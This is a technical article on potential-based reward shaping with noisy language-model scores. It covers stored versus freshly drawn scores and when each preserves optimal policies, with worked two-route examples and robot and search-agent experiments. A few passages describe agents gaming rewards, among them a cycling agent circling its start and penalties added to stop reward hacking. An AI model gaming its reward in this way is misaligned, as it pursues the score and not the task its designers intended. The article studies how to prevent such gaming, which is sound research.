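# When resampled language-model potentials still preserve optimal policies in expectation

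## Potential-based shaping and three ways to use a noisy score

Potential-based reward shaping is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The method gives each situation a number for how promising it is. At each step, the agent earns extra reward for moving somewhere more promising and loses reward for moving somewhere less promising. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these adjustments to the reward do not change the agent's best behaviour, however bad the numbers are. Their proof assumes one number per situation, but some recent systems get the numbers from a language model, which can rate the same situation 0.3 on one occasion and 0.5 on the next. Whether the result still holds for these systems depends on how they use the model's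 ratings.

### Returns and optimal policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current one.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discounted return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and later rewards count for less. A policy's value is its average discounted return over many runs, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

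Many tasks give a reward only on success. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that until the agent first succeeds by chance, all its runs have the same return, so it has no signal to learn from. A designer can add bonuses for progress, but careless bonuses change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of states, where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a step forward brings +2 and a step back −1, so the rider gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips add up to more than any reward for reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998. They rewarded a cycling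 agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The fix in Klassen's example is a penalty of 3 for every step back. A round trip then has a net penalty of 2, the same as before the bonus was added.

### The 1999 theorem

The general form of that cure starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. On a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds to the reward the shaping term

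γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)].

The potential of s₁ appears twice with weight γ, once added and once subtracted, so it cancels. The potentials of all other states between the first and the last cancel in the same way, and the sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term tends to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, which leaves only −Φ(s₀).

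The agent cannot influence −Φ(s₀), because the run has already begun in s₀ when it makes its first choice. The shaped return, which is the discounted sum of task rewards and shaping terms, is therefore the ordinary return minus a constant. All policies lose the same amount, so the optimal ones stay optimal. This property is called policy invariance. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal for the same reason.

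The slides contain a second derivation that later becomes useful, because it shows which step breaks when scores are noisy. Write Q(s, a) for the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where R is the reward for the transition, the average runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

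Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the shaped task has action values Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so their ranking doesn't change. The derivation works only if Φ(s′) has the same value in the shaping term and inside the maximum.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any other change to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) explains that for every shaping reward outside the potential-based form, some decision process exists in which it changes the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the converse only denies other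 forms a guarantee that holds whatever the environment's dynamics. It does not show that useful shaping must be potential-based, as readers sometimes assume. If a shaping term built from noisy scores departs from the potential-based form, it loses that guarantee, but one still has to work out whether it does any harm in a given set-up.

### Why the last state must score zero

Most training runs end after finitely many steps, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. It depends on where the run ended and how long it took, both of which the agent can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can make an agent prefer the worse of two terminal states (states that end the run). The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. The starting state has potential 0.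 With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. At γ = 0.9, the shaped values are 900 and 109.

The final state must have zero potential, Φ(s_N) = 0, so that the last step removes whatever potential the agent has gathered. Cancelling the shaping term on the final step does not help, because the same unequal potentials could occur one state earlier. The rule also applies when a time limit ends a run. The state where the run stops must have zero potential in that run, but it can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

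A language model asked how close the agent is to completing its goal would sensibly rate a finished task near 1, so the program around the model has to replace that rating with this zero. Müller and Kudenko write the zero into their definition of the potential.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) are less careful about runs that stop. They propose a language model's progress score as the potential. Their proof lets the discounted potential of the last state vanish over an infinite run, so it doesn't cover runs that stop, where this term is left over. They check the theorem numerically on a chain of three states with γ = 0.9, where the best policy earns 0.90. With a potential of 1 everywhere, its shaped value is 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the leftover term, γ² times the terminal state's potential. The best policy remains the best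 in their check, but it is the only one of the four policies that reaches the end, so the leftover term could only help it.

### The two-route example

A small decision problem illustrates the theorem, and later sections reuse it. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent begins in a start state with score 0.2 and moves left or right, with no reward for that move. The left state has score 0.3 and the right state has score 0.8. The next step ends the run, with a reward of 1.0 from the left state or 0.9 from the right. The terminal state has score 0.

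| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Task return | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Shaped reward, first step | 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52 |
| Shaped reward, second step | 1.0 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.9 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.10 |
| Shaped return | 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.70 | 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.61 |

Left is the better route by 0.09 both before and after shaping, because shaping lowers the return of each route by 0.2, the score of the start. The scorer wrongly rates right above left, so right looks better by 0.45 on the first step. The second step more than cancels that advantage, because shaping subtracts more for leaving a state with a high score than for leaving one with a low score.

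A bad potential can therefore waste an agent's time, but it cannot change which route is best. The agent will be drawn to the right until it learns what the second step brings. Müller and Kudenko take their potential from a small, cheap vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text). They accept that its judgements are less accurate because, in their set-up, errors slow learning but leave the optimal policy unchanged.

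A good potential speeds up learning. Suppose each state's score equalled the best return still available from it: 0.9 at the start, 1.0 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Going left would give a shaped reward of 0 at both steps, while going right would give −0.09 on the first step, so the agent would get immediate feedback that going right was a mistake.

The cancellation requires subtracting each state's score when the agent leaves it. Without the subtraction, the agent receives the score of each state it enters as a plain bonus. Going left then totals 0.3 + 0.90 = 1.20 and going right totals 0.8 + 0.81 = 1.61, so the agent learns to go right.

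Potential-based shaping also needs the same discount throughout to preserve optimal policies. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses two. It forms the shaping terms with γ but adds up the rewards with a smaller discount, γρ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. A pretrained model, used without further training, places the agent's situation on an ordered list of milestones, and the highest milestone reached sets the potential. Because the discounts differ, the potentials of the intermediate states no longer cancel. At ρ = 0.5 the two-route example gives 0.07 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.385 for left and 0.52 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.565 for right, so the wrong route scores higher. Without shaping, the task rewards at the same smaller discount would still favour left, by 0.45 to 0.405, so the smaller discount alone does not cause the error.

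Zhao and colleagues deliberately keep those intermediate potentials in the sum to credit progress in runs that may still fail, and they state that the result is not policy-invariant shaping. In two text-based simulated environments, their method raised task success by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points over training on final outcomes alone, for all three models they trained. Giving up the invariance guarantee can therefore improve results when the potentials are good, but it leaves the designer dependent on their quality.

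### Each state is scored twice

The left state's score, 0.3, appears in both the second and third rows of the table. It is added in the first step, when the agent arrives (the arrival score), and subtracted in the second, when the agent leaves (the departure score). The theorem assumes that these two scores are equal. With a language model they may differ, because the model samples its answers randomly and may return a different number for each query.

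Write Aₜ for the arrival score of the state at step t and Dₜ for its departure score. The arrival score belongs to the step before, which has weight γᵗ⁻¹, and the shaping term multiplies it by another γ. The departure score has weight γᵗ. Both therefore carry weight γᵗ, and for a run of N steps that ends in a state with score zero,

shaped return = task return − D₀ + γ(A₁ − D₁) + γ²(A₂ − D₂) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(A_N₋₁ − D_N₋₁).

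The difference Aₜ − Dₜ is the score gap for that visit. The start has no arrival score and the end has no departure score, so only the states in between have gaps. When every gap is zero, the formula reduces to the telescoped result above.

A system can handle the model's answers in three ways:

- **Stored score.** The program asks the model about a state once, keeps the answer, and uses it for every arrival and departure from then on.
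- **One draw per visit.** The program asks again whenever the agent enters a state, and holds on to that answer until the agent leaves. A later visit may get a different score, which makes the potential one that changes over time, a case for the next section.
- **Fresh draw.** The program asks the model anew at each use, once for the arrival and once for the departure.

Müller and Kudenko's system belongs with the stored scores, at least between updates. Their vision-language model only compares pairs of images. They fit a neural network to those comparisons and use its output as the potential. The network returns the same number for the same image until they retrain it.

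Hounwanou and colleagues describe something closer to drawing a new score each time. They give the model a subgoal and a description of the state and ask for a single number between 0 and 1. They estimate that shaping would take roughly two model calls per environment step. If the program saved the score from when the agent entered a state and reused it when the agent left, it would need only one call per step, so two calls imply that the model rates each state again as the agent leaves. The two ratings can differ unless the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, whereas the proof treats Φ as a fixed function. No training result bears on the question yet, because Hounwanou and colleagues switched shaping off in their training run. On their hardware, the extra calls would have stretched the run to weeks.

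In the two-route example, suppose the model's scores vary around their earlier values of 0.3 and 0.8, while the start's score stays at 0.2. One run along each route might go as follows.

| Arrangement | Left: arrival, departure | Left: gap | Left: shaped return | Right: arrival, departure | Right: gap | Right: shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored score | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.61 |
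| One draw per visit | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Fresh draw | 0.2, 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.9, 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.79 |

With one draw per visit, the scores change but the shaped returns exactly match those of the stored score, because any effect an odd answer has on arrival cancels on departure. Only fresh draws leave a difference between the arrival and departure scores. This difference lowers the shaped return by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on the left route and raises it by the same amount on the right, which puts the worse route ahead by 0.27.

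Very little noise can do this. Left leads by 0.09 and the discount multiplies each gap by 0.9, so the order flips on any pair of runs in which the right-hand gap exceeds the left-hand one by more than 0.1. But whether a policy is optimal depends on its average return over many runs, so a single pair can't show whether the guarantee has failed.

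## When one score is stored and used twice

If the program reuses each arrival score at departure, every score gap is zero and the shaped return is the task return minus D₀, the score of the start. This holds on every run, not only on average, so it needs no assumption about the noise. The scores cancel even if they are biased, vary widely between visits or depend on one another.

### Potentials that change over time

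The 1999 theorem covers a potential that never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the agent learns. They write Φ(s, t) for the potential of state s at time t and define the shaping term as

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The timing condition lies in that definition of t. When the agent leaves a state, the program must subtract the potential the state had on arrival, even if the potential has changed since.

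The proof again uses a telescoping sum. Both uses of an intermediate potential have the same time stamp, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains. In Bahrpeyma's restatement of the theorem, the conditions at the end of a run are the same as for a fixed potential, except that if a run never ends, the potentials must be bounded over time as well as over states.

In the two-route example, a program that ignores the timing condition can reverse the ranking of the routes. Suppose the left state has score 0.3 when the agent arrives, and an update raises it to 0.5 before the agent leaves. Subtracting 0.5 gives a shaped return of 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is below the right-hand route's 0.61. Subtracting the old 0.3 gives the correct return of 0.70.

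One draw per visit is a special case of this result, because the theorem does not require a state's potential at one time to resemble its potential at another. If the program drew all the scores in advance and stored them in a table with a row for each state and a column for each time step, that table would be a potential that changes over time. On each visit the program would read one entry and use it twice, so the scores would cancel no matter what numbers the table contained.

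Devlin and Kudenko tested this case in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 100. Whenever the agent entered a state, the program drew a random potential between 0 and 50 for it, then subtracted the same number at the next step. The noise in a single shaping term could therefore be 50 times the step penalty. In a second version, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 100 repeats of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route with either random potential, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Some researchers had believed that an agent could not settle on a policy before its rewards settled.

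### The noise in the first score

The only noise left in the shaped return comes from D₀. Suppose the model scores the start of the two-route example again in each run and returns 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. If the score is 0.1, the shaped return is 0.80 for the left route and 0.71 for the right. If it is 0.3, the returns are 0.60 and 0.51. The left route's return is 0.09 higher in both cases. The program draws the score before the agent's first choice, so no action in the run can affect it.

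This noise can still slow learning, because an agent cannot try both routes in the same run. It may go left when the start has score 0.3 and get 0.60, then go right when the start has score 0.1 and get 0.71. It then needs more runs to learn that left is better. The same problem occurs at later states, because the shaped return from any state onward is the task return from that state minus its current score. This offset is the same for all actions on one visit but differs between visits. A designer can remove the noise in D₀ by giving the first state of every run the same constant score, but the offsets at later states remain.

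Devlin and Kudenko's result also requires the agent to choose actions by comparing their values, as most agents do. If the agent instead responded to the absolute size of those values, the offset would affect its choices.

Actions can affect D₀ in one indirect way: if the potential is a network trained on what the agent has seen, behaviour in early runs can change the start's score in later ones. The cancellation still holds within each later run because the score comes before the first choice. But for potentials that depend on the learner's own data or parameters, Bahrpeyma limits the theorem to an enlarged process that includes those quantities, and warns that invariance in the original task does not follow automatically.

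### Turning noisy labels into one score per state

In VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko's image-comparing system, the agent first explores for 10,000 steps while the program collects images. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program picks 20 random pairs of images and prompts the vision-language model to choose which image is closer to a goal such as opening a drawer. The model outputs 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no preference.

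The program then trains a network that gives each image x a number r(x). Training fits these numbers to the answers by assuming that image x beats image y with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

The program computes the potential by mapping r(x) into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplying the result by 0.9. This factor keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a positive shaped reward.

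In this design, sampling noise enters only through the labels. For the kitchen tasks, the model runs at temperature 0.7, so the same pair of images can get different labels. Once the network has trained on an odd label, it gives the image the same wrong score on arrival and on departure. The error in the potential is therefore fixed and cannot change the optimal policy. Each retraining changes the potential, and the program then recomputes the shaping rewards it has saved from earlier steps. A later section covers saved rewards that mix old and new scores.

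Müller and Kudenko measured label quality on 100 images per task from expert runs. They gave the model all 10,000 ordered pairs and checked its answers against the true distances between robot, object and goal. A model that always chose the same position in the pair would be right 49.5% of the time. The first four tasks below come from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and the last three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen.

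| Task | Labelling model | Labels correct | Second image preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Window-open | Ovis2 | 54.7% | 93.6% |
| Drawer-open | Ovis2 | 47.7% | 93.4% |
| Door-open | Ovis2 | 48.5% | 88.6% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 75.3% | 39.5% |
| Top-burner | Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 40.8% |
| Light-switch | Qwen3-VL | 60.4% | 55.9% |

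Every pair appears in both orders, so a model that based its choices only on image content would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it in at least four out of five comparisons.

This bias hides some of the information in the labels. When a model picks the second image in both orders, one answer is right and the other wrong, so the pair gives the network no information about which image is better. On window-open, Ovis2 picked the first image only 639 times, so it favoured the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 distinct pairs. To reach its overall accuracy of 54.7%, it must have been right on at least 90% of those. During training, the contradictory answers pull two images' scores together, and the few consistent ones set the order. By the same calculation, the consistent answers on drawer-open were wrong more often than right.

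### Robot tests with wrong labels

The main comparison was with RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues. It trains the same kind of network on a model's preferences but gives the agent the network's output directly as a reward. Müller and Kudenko added the task's sparse reward to that output so that both methods had the same information. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being in a high-scoring state, the same kind of bonus that led the agent down the wrong route in the two-route example.

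Over five runs per method, RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on window-open and microwave, but it interfered with learning on button-press, top-burner and light-switch. VLM-PBRS improved on the sparse reward alone in all five tasks, and on button-press it learned faster than an agent with a detailed human-designed reward. On drawer-open and door-open, where the labels were no better than chance, VLM-PBRS did slightly better than the sparse reward alone.

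Both methods use one stored score per image, so the experiment is evidence for subtracting the score on departure. It doesn't measure how much storing the score helps, because no version of the system gets a new score at each use.

In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door-open task with a program that knew the right answers and flipped a chosen share of them. They ran each setting 20 times. The agents learned faster with more accurate labels, and began to improve on the sparse-reward baseline at 60% accuracy. Below 50%, they tended to do worse than the baseline early in training. Even when every label was wrong, they still learned the sparse task.

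The all-wrong setting is harsher than random labels because answers at 0% accuracy agree perfectly, so the network learns a potential that steers the agent away from the goal. At 50% accuracy, the answers contradict each other and the scores flatten out. Müller and Kudenko's account of the all-wrong setting is not quite consistent, since they also write that all the VLM-PBRS runs outperformed the sparse baseline. They suggest that even misdirected shaping may make the agent explore more.

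Five runs are enough to reveal a large effect, such as a reward that regularly stops the agent from learning the task, but they give little information about how often a method fails. With the sparse reward, the agent either finds the goal by chance and then converges quickly or never finds it, so an average over five runs mostly reflects how many of them found the goal. A method that fails in 45% of runs would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. With 20 runs, a method that fails in 14% of runs would have the same chance of succeeding in all of them. No number of runs can establish policy invariance, which is a claim about all policies and needs a proof. The experiments test whether a learner gets near the optimum with a limited training budget, and it can fail to do so even when the theorem holds.

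### Repeated rankings

An earlier system used repeated questions to make the scores themselves less misleading. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, asked language models to rank pairs of consecutive states, sometimes several times per pair, and trained a scoring network on the answers. They proved that as the answers for a pair approach an even split, the scores of its two states converge. The agent therefore gets almost no shaping from such pairs. For a single pair, if a share c of the answers favours the first state, the training loss is lowest when that state's score exceeds the second's by ln(c/(1 − c)). The difference is 2.20 at 90% agreement, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%.

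Lin and colleagues tested rankings with artificial errors that made them only 60% accurate. The agent's return was near zero when the network was given one answer per pair, but almost optimal, on average over three runs, when it was given ten. They drew the errors at random for each answer, which is when repetition helps most. If a model makes the same mistake every time, asking again only makes the network more confident in that mistake.

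The network gives each state one score, so the score is the same when the agent arrives as when it leaves. But Lin and colleagues define the reward as the new score minus the old one, without the discount factor, and use it in place of the task reward instead of adding it. The final state also can't have a score of zero, because its score is the agent's only signal of success. If the finished task has a score of 1.0 on both routes in the two-route example, going left earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 and going right earns 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.78, so the agent goes right. In most of their experiments, they also subtracted a constant penalty at each step to prevent reward hacking. Policy invariance does not apply to this reward, and the results depend on whether the rankings describe the task correctly.

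### Reading a probability instead of sampling an answer

A program with access to a model's internals can get a score without sampling any text. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for language models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. After each search, the program gives the conversation so far to a second model, the teacher, and computes the probability that the teacher assigns to the correct answer, or to any correct answer if there are several. The potential is the logarithm of that probability, and the shaping reward for a turn is the change in the potential times a scaling factor α. There is no discounting, and the potential at the end is zero.

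Suppose two searches raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.5. With α = 1, the shaping rewards are 0.69 and 0.92, and the final step, where the potential goes to zero, adds 0.69, for a total of 2.30. If two bad searches instead lower the probability to 0.05 and then to 0.02, the rewards are −0.69 and −0.92, and the final step adds 3.91. The total is again 2.30, or −ln 0.1, because it depends only on the initial probability. The agent gets immediate feedback on which searches helped, but it can't increase its total shaping reward by finding text that only raises the teacher's probability.

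The teacher is a frozen copy of the model being trained. Xie and colleagues refresh it periodically, but only between batches of runs, so both uses of a score within a run come from the same teacher and the timing condition holds. Refreshing it about every 200 training steps worked best. Keeping the same teacher for all 500 steps worked less well, but still better than no shaping.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.7% exactly correct answers across seven question sets when trained with shaping, compared with 37.3% when trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, rewarded only for final answers. Across five models, the relative gains ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%. The teacher's readings added about 12% to the computation, and 16 to 18% to the time per step on the two models that Xie and colleagues timed.

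The choice of teacher affected the results far more than the theorem would suggest. When Xie and colleagues gave the same 7-billion-parameter model a teacher from another model family, Llama 3.1, its score fell to 29.0%, well below the result without shaping. With another Qwen model as teacher, it scored 30.0%. Either teacher defines a valid potential, so the optimal policy was the same, but training didn't get close to it. Xie and colleagues suspect that a teacher which behaves differently from the learner rewards searches that the learner cannot use. Müller and Kudenko's robot agents eventually overcame labels that were all wrong, but here a poorly matched potential left the score more than a fifth below the unshaped result within the available training time.

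This method needs a known correct answer and access to the model's probabilities. It suits training on questions with an answer key, but it offers no direct way to rate the progress of a robot or an open-ended project.

### Cached answers and fixed seeds

A designer who wants to keep asking a language model for plain numerical scores can save them in a cache, a table that maps each prompt to the first score it received. For policy invariance, the table needs only one entry, the score of the agent's current state.

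A permanent cache saves further calls if the same states come up again, as they do in a maze. In tasks with camera images or long conversations, exact repeats are rare, so the table grows with almost every step and saves few calls. A permanent cache also preserves unlucky scores. If the model usually rates a dead end at 0.2 but gives 0.9 the first time, the agent will be drawn there until it learns otherwise from the task reward. Storing the average of five answers makes this less likely but takes five model calls for each new state. With one draw per visit, a bad score lasts only until the agent leaves, but the scores stay noisy throughout training.

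When the model or prompt changes, replacing cached scores between runs is safe, but replacing them during a run is safe only if the program still subtracts the old score for the agent's current state. If many copies of the agent train in parallel, each must keep the score it received when it entered its current state, even if another copy overwrites the shared cache entry.

The alternative is to fix the seed, the number that starts the model's random sampling, so that the same prompt should produce the same answer. This needs no storage, but the program still makes two calls per step unless it also saves the answer. Both calls must use the same prompt and model version. A prompt that includes a step counter or the latest action will differ between arrival at a state and departure from it, and the scores can then differ despite the seed. Even identical prompts may produce different scores,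 since some systems give varying answers at temperature zero, which involves no random sampling. Saving the score avoids these problems, so a fixed seed is mainly useful for reproducing an experiment.

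## When a new score is drawn at each use

With fresh draws, the arrival and departure scores of a state differ by chance, and the shaped return keeps the leftover sum from the first section:

shaped return = task return − D₀ + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ), for t ≥ 1.

On a single pair of runs this sum can put the worse route ahead, but the ranking of policies depends only on its average.

### Why the leftover sum averages to zero

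Suppose the arrival and departure scores of a state s have the same average, called the mean score m(s), regardless of what happened earlier in the run or which action the agent chooses in s.

Under any policy, and at any visit t after the start, the arrival score averages m(sₜ) when everything up to the agent's arrival in sₜ is held fixed, because the score has not yet been drawn. The departure score also averages m(sₜ), even when the arrival score and the agent's next action are held fixed as well. The gap Aₜ − Dₜ therefore averages zero after every possible history, so it averages zero over all runs. The sum of these gaps over all visits, each multiplied by γᵗ, also averages zero. This holds even for runs that never end, as long as the scores are bounded and γ is below 1.

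Only D₀ remains. It averages m(s₀), and the policy has no influence on where runs begin. For every policy π,

average shaped return of π = average task return of π − average of m(s₀).

All policies lose the same amount, so their whole ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. For example, a policy that beats another by 0.09 in the original task also beats it by 0.09 in the shaped one.

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to control the software around a language-model agent, proves an equation of the same form for potentials fixed in advance. Its constant is the average potential of the starting state. When a new score is drawn at each use, the mean score replaces the potential.

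In the two-route example, suppose the model scores the left state 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability at each use, and the right state 0.7 or 0.9. The start keeps its score of 0.2.

| Score gap | Probability | Left: shaped return | Right: shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| +0.2 | 1/4 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The averages equal the shaped returns from the stored scores. But if the agent tries each route once, the right-hand route still has the higher return in 5 of 16 cases.

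### The mean score acts as the potential

A second proof looks at one step instead of a whole run. The step from s to s′ has the shaped reward R + γA′ − D, where A′ is the arrival score of s′ and D is the departure score of s. With s, s′ and the action held fixed, its average is

R + γm(s′) − m(s).

This is ordinary shaping with m as the potential. The Bellman equation depends on the reward only through its average, so two reward schemes with the same averages have the same action values. The noisy task therefore has action values Q(s, a) − m(s), and by the 1999 theorem it has the same optimal policies as the original task.

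The derivation in the first section required the next state's potential to have the same value in the shaping term and inside the maximum. With fresh draws, the shaping term contains the random A′, while the values inside the maximum are shifted by the fixed number m(s′). The two differ on almost every step, but the equation still holds if their averages agree. Its maximum is over true average values, which contain no noise. A later section covers algorithms that take the maximum over their own noisy estimates instead.

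Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change an S′-redistribution, which is any change to the rewards that preserves the average reward of each action in each state over the possible next states. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, adding 0.1 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 0.1 from the reward for reaching the other is an S′-redistribution. They proved that two reward functions give a policy the same action values if and only if the functions differ by an S′-redistribution.

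Skalse and colleagues define the reward as a fixed function of the state, the action and the next state. A noisy scorer fits this definition if the two scores used in a step are counted as part of the next state. Arriving on the left with an arrival score of 0.2 and arriving there with 0.4 are then different outcomes, and the model's randomness becomes part of the environment's. This makes the shaped reward a fixed function, and replacing every score by its mean is an S′-redistribution. The theorem assumes finitely many states, and scores given to two decimals keep the number finite because only 101 are possible between 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues also sketch a direct extension to random rewards, in which only the mean reward of each transition matters for the average return.

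The result also holds for agents that do not simply pick the best action. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes every action some of the time, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's advantage over the average. Maximum-entropy methods reward the agent for varying its choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that neither potential-based shaping nor S′-redistribution changes either kind of policy. Shaping with fresh draws combines these two transformations, so it does not change the policies either.

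An S′-redistribution is usually tied to one environment. If the probabilities of the two next states in the example changed from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the bonus and the penalty would no longer cancel, and the action would gain 0.08 on average. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the transition probabilities change, the average rewards after an S′-redistribution can be anything. Fresh scores avoid this problem because the score of whichever next state occurs averages m(s′). The noise therefore averages out within each transition, whatever the transition probabilities are. The result still holds if the agent moves to an environment with different dynamics, provided states are still scored the same way on arrival and departure.

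### What the scores may get wrong

The condition requires only that a state's arrival and departure scores have the same average. If the model overrates the right-hand state by 0.3 every time, the error is part of m and slows learning, but it does not change the ranking of policies. The noise can be larger in some states than in others, and a state's two scores can have different distributions. For example, the arrival score can always be 0.8 while the departure score is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest.

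The two draws also don't have to be independent, because dependence affects how noisy the shaped return is but not its average. If the model tends to repeat its earlier answer, the gaps between the draws shrink. If it always repeats it, the gaps vanish and the scheme is equivalent to using one stored score.

The relevant average is that of the final number the program puts into the shaping term. A designer may therefore round, clip or rescale the model's answers, as long as the program does the same at both uses. The result also covers the system of Hounwanou and colleagues, where the mean score depends on both the state and the subgoal. However, the averages can differ if the subgoal changes between arrival and departure, as discussed in the next section.

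Errors in a potential do much less harm than errors in a task reward. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to corrupt a reward: adding new Gaussian noise at every query, and adding a fixed bump that raises the reward of some actions by the same amount each time. In a task reward, the noise averages out, but a large enough bump changes which action is best. Neither error can change the ranking of actions if it occurs in a potential instead.

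### A yes-or-no judge

The mean score can be informative even when no single score is. Suppose the prompt asks whether the agent is on course to succeed, and the program counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The mean score of a state is then the probability that the model answers yes for that state, which acts as the potential.

If the model answers yes 30% of the time in the left state and 80% of the time in the right, the mean scores match those of the two-route example. On the left, the gap is −1 or +1 with probability 0.21 each and otherwise 0, so the shaped return is −0.20, 1.60 or 0.70. On the right, the gap is −1 or +1 with probability 0.16 each and otherwise 0, so the shaped return is −0.29, 1.51 or 0.61. The average returns are again 0.70 on the left and 0.61 on the right.

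These swings are ten times the difference between the routes. By a common rule of thumb, a measured difference counts as real if it is at least twice its standard error. The agent would then need about 300 runs of each route to tell which is better, compared with 16 when the scores vary by only 0.1 up or down.

Asking the model five times and averaging the answers keeps the same potential and divides the variance of each score by five. A majority vote over the five answers comes out as yes 16% of the time on the left and 94% on the right. These averages differ from those of a single answer, so the vote gives a different potential, which is also valid. If the program can read the probability of a yes from the model's internals, much as Xie and colleagues read the probability of a correct answer, it gets the mean score with no sampling noise.

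An error-prone judge is a bigger problem when its verdict is the task reward itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a judge that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Let J be 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by J. If J is positive, training improves the model, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. At J = 0, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and below zero the model learns to give wrong ones. Even when J is positive, errors can lower the accuracy at which the model settles. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves this for random grading errors under a common way of training language models, though the model still improves on its starting point.

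A potential has no such threshold: even a judge that is wrong more often than right leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### How much noise fresh draws add

Let every score be an independent draw with variance σ². The noise in one shaping term is γ times the error in the arrival score, minus the error in the departure score, so its variance is σ²(1 + γ²). Discounting multiplies the variance of step t by γ²ᵗ. In a task that never ends, these variances form a geometric series with the sum

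added variance = σ²(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ²).

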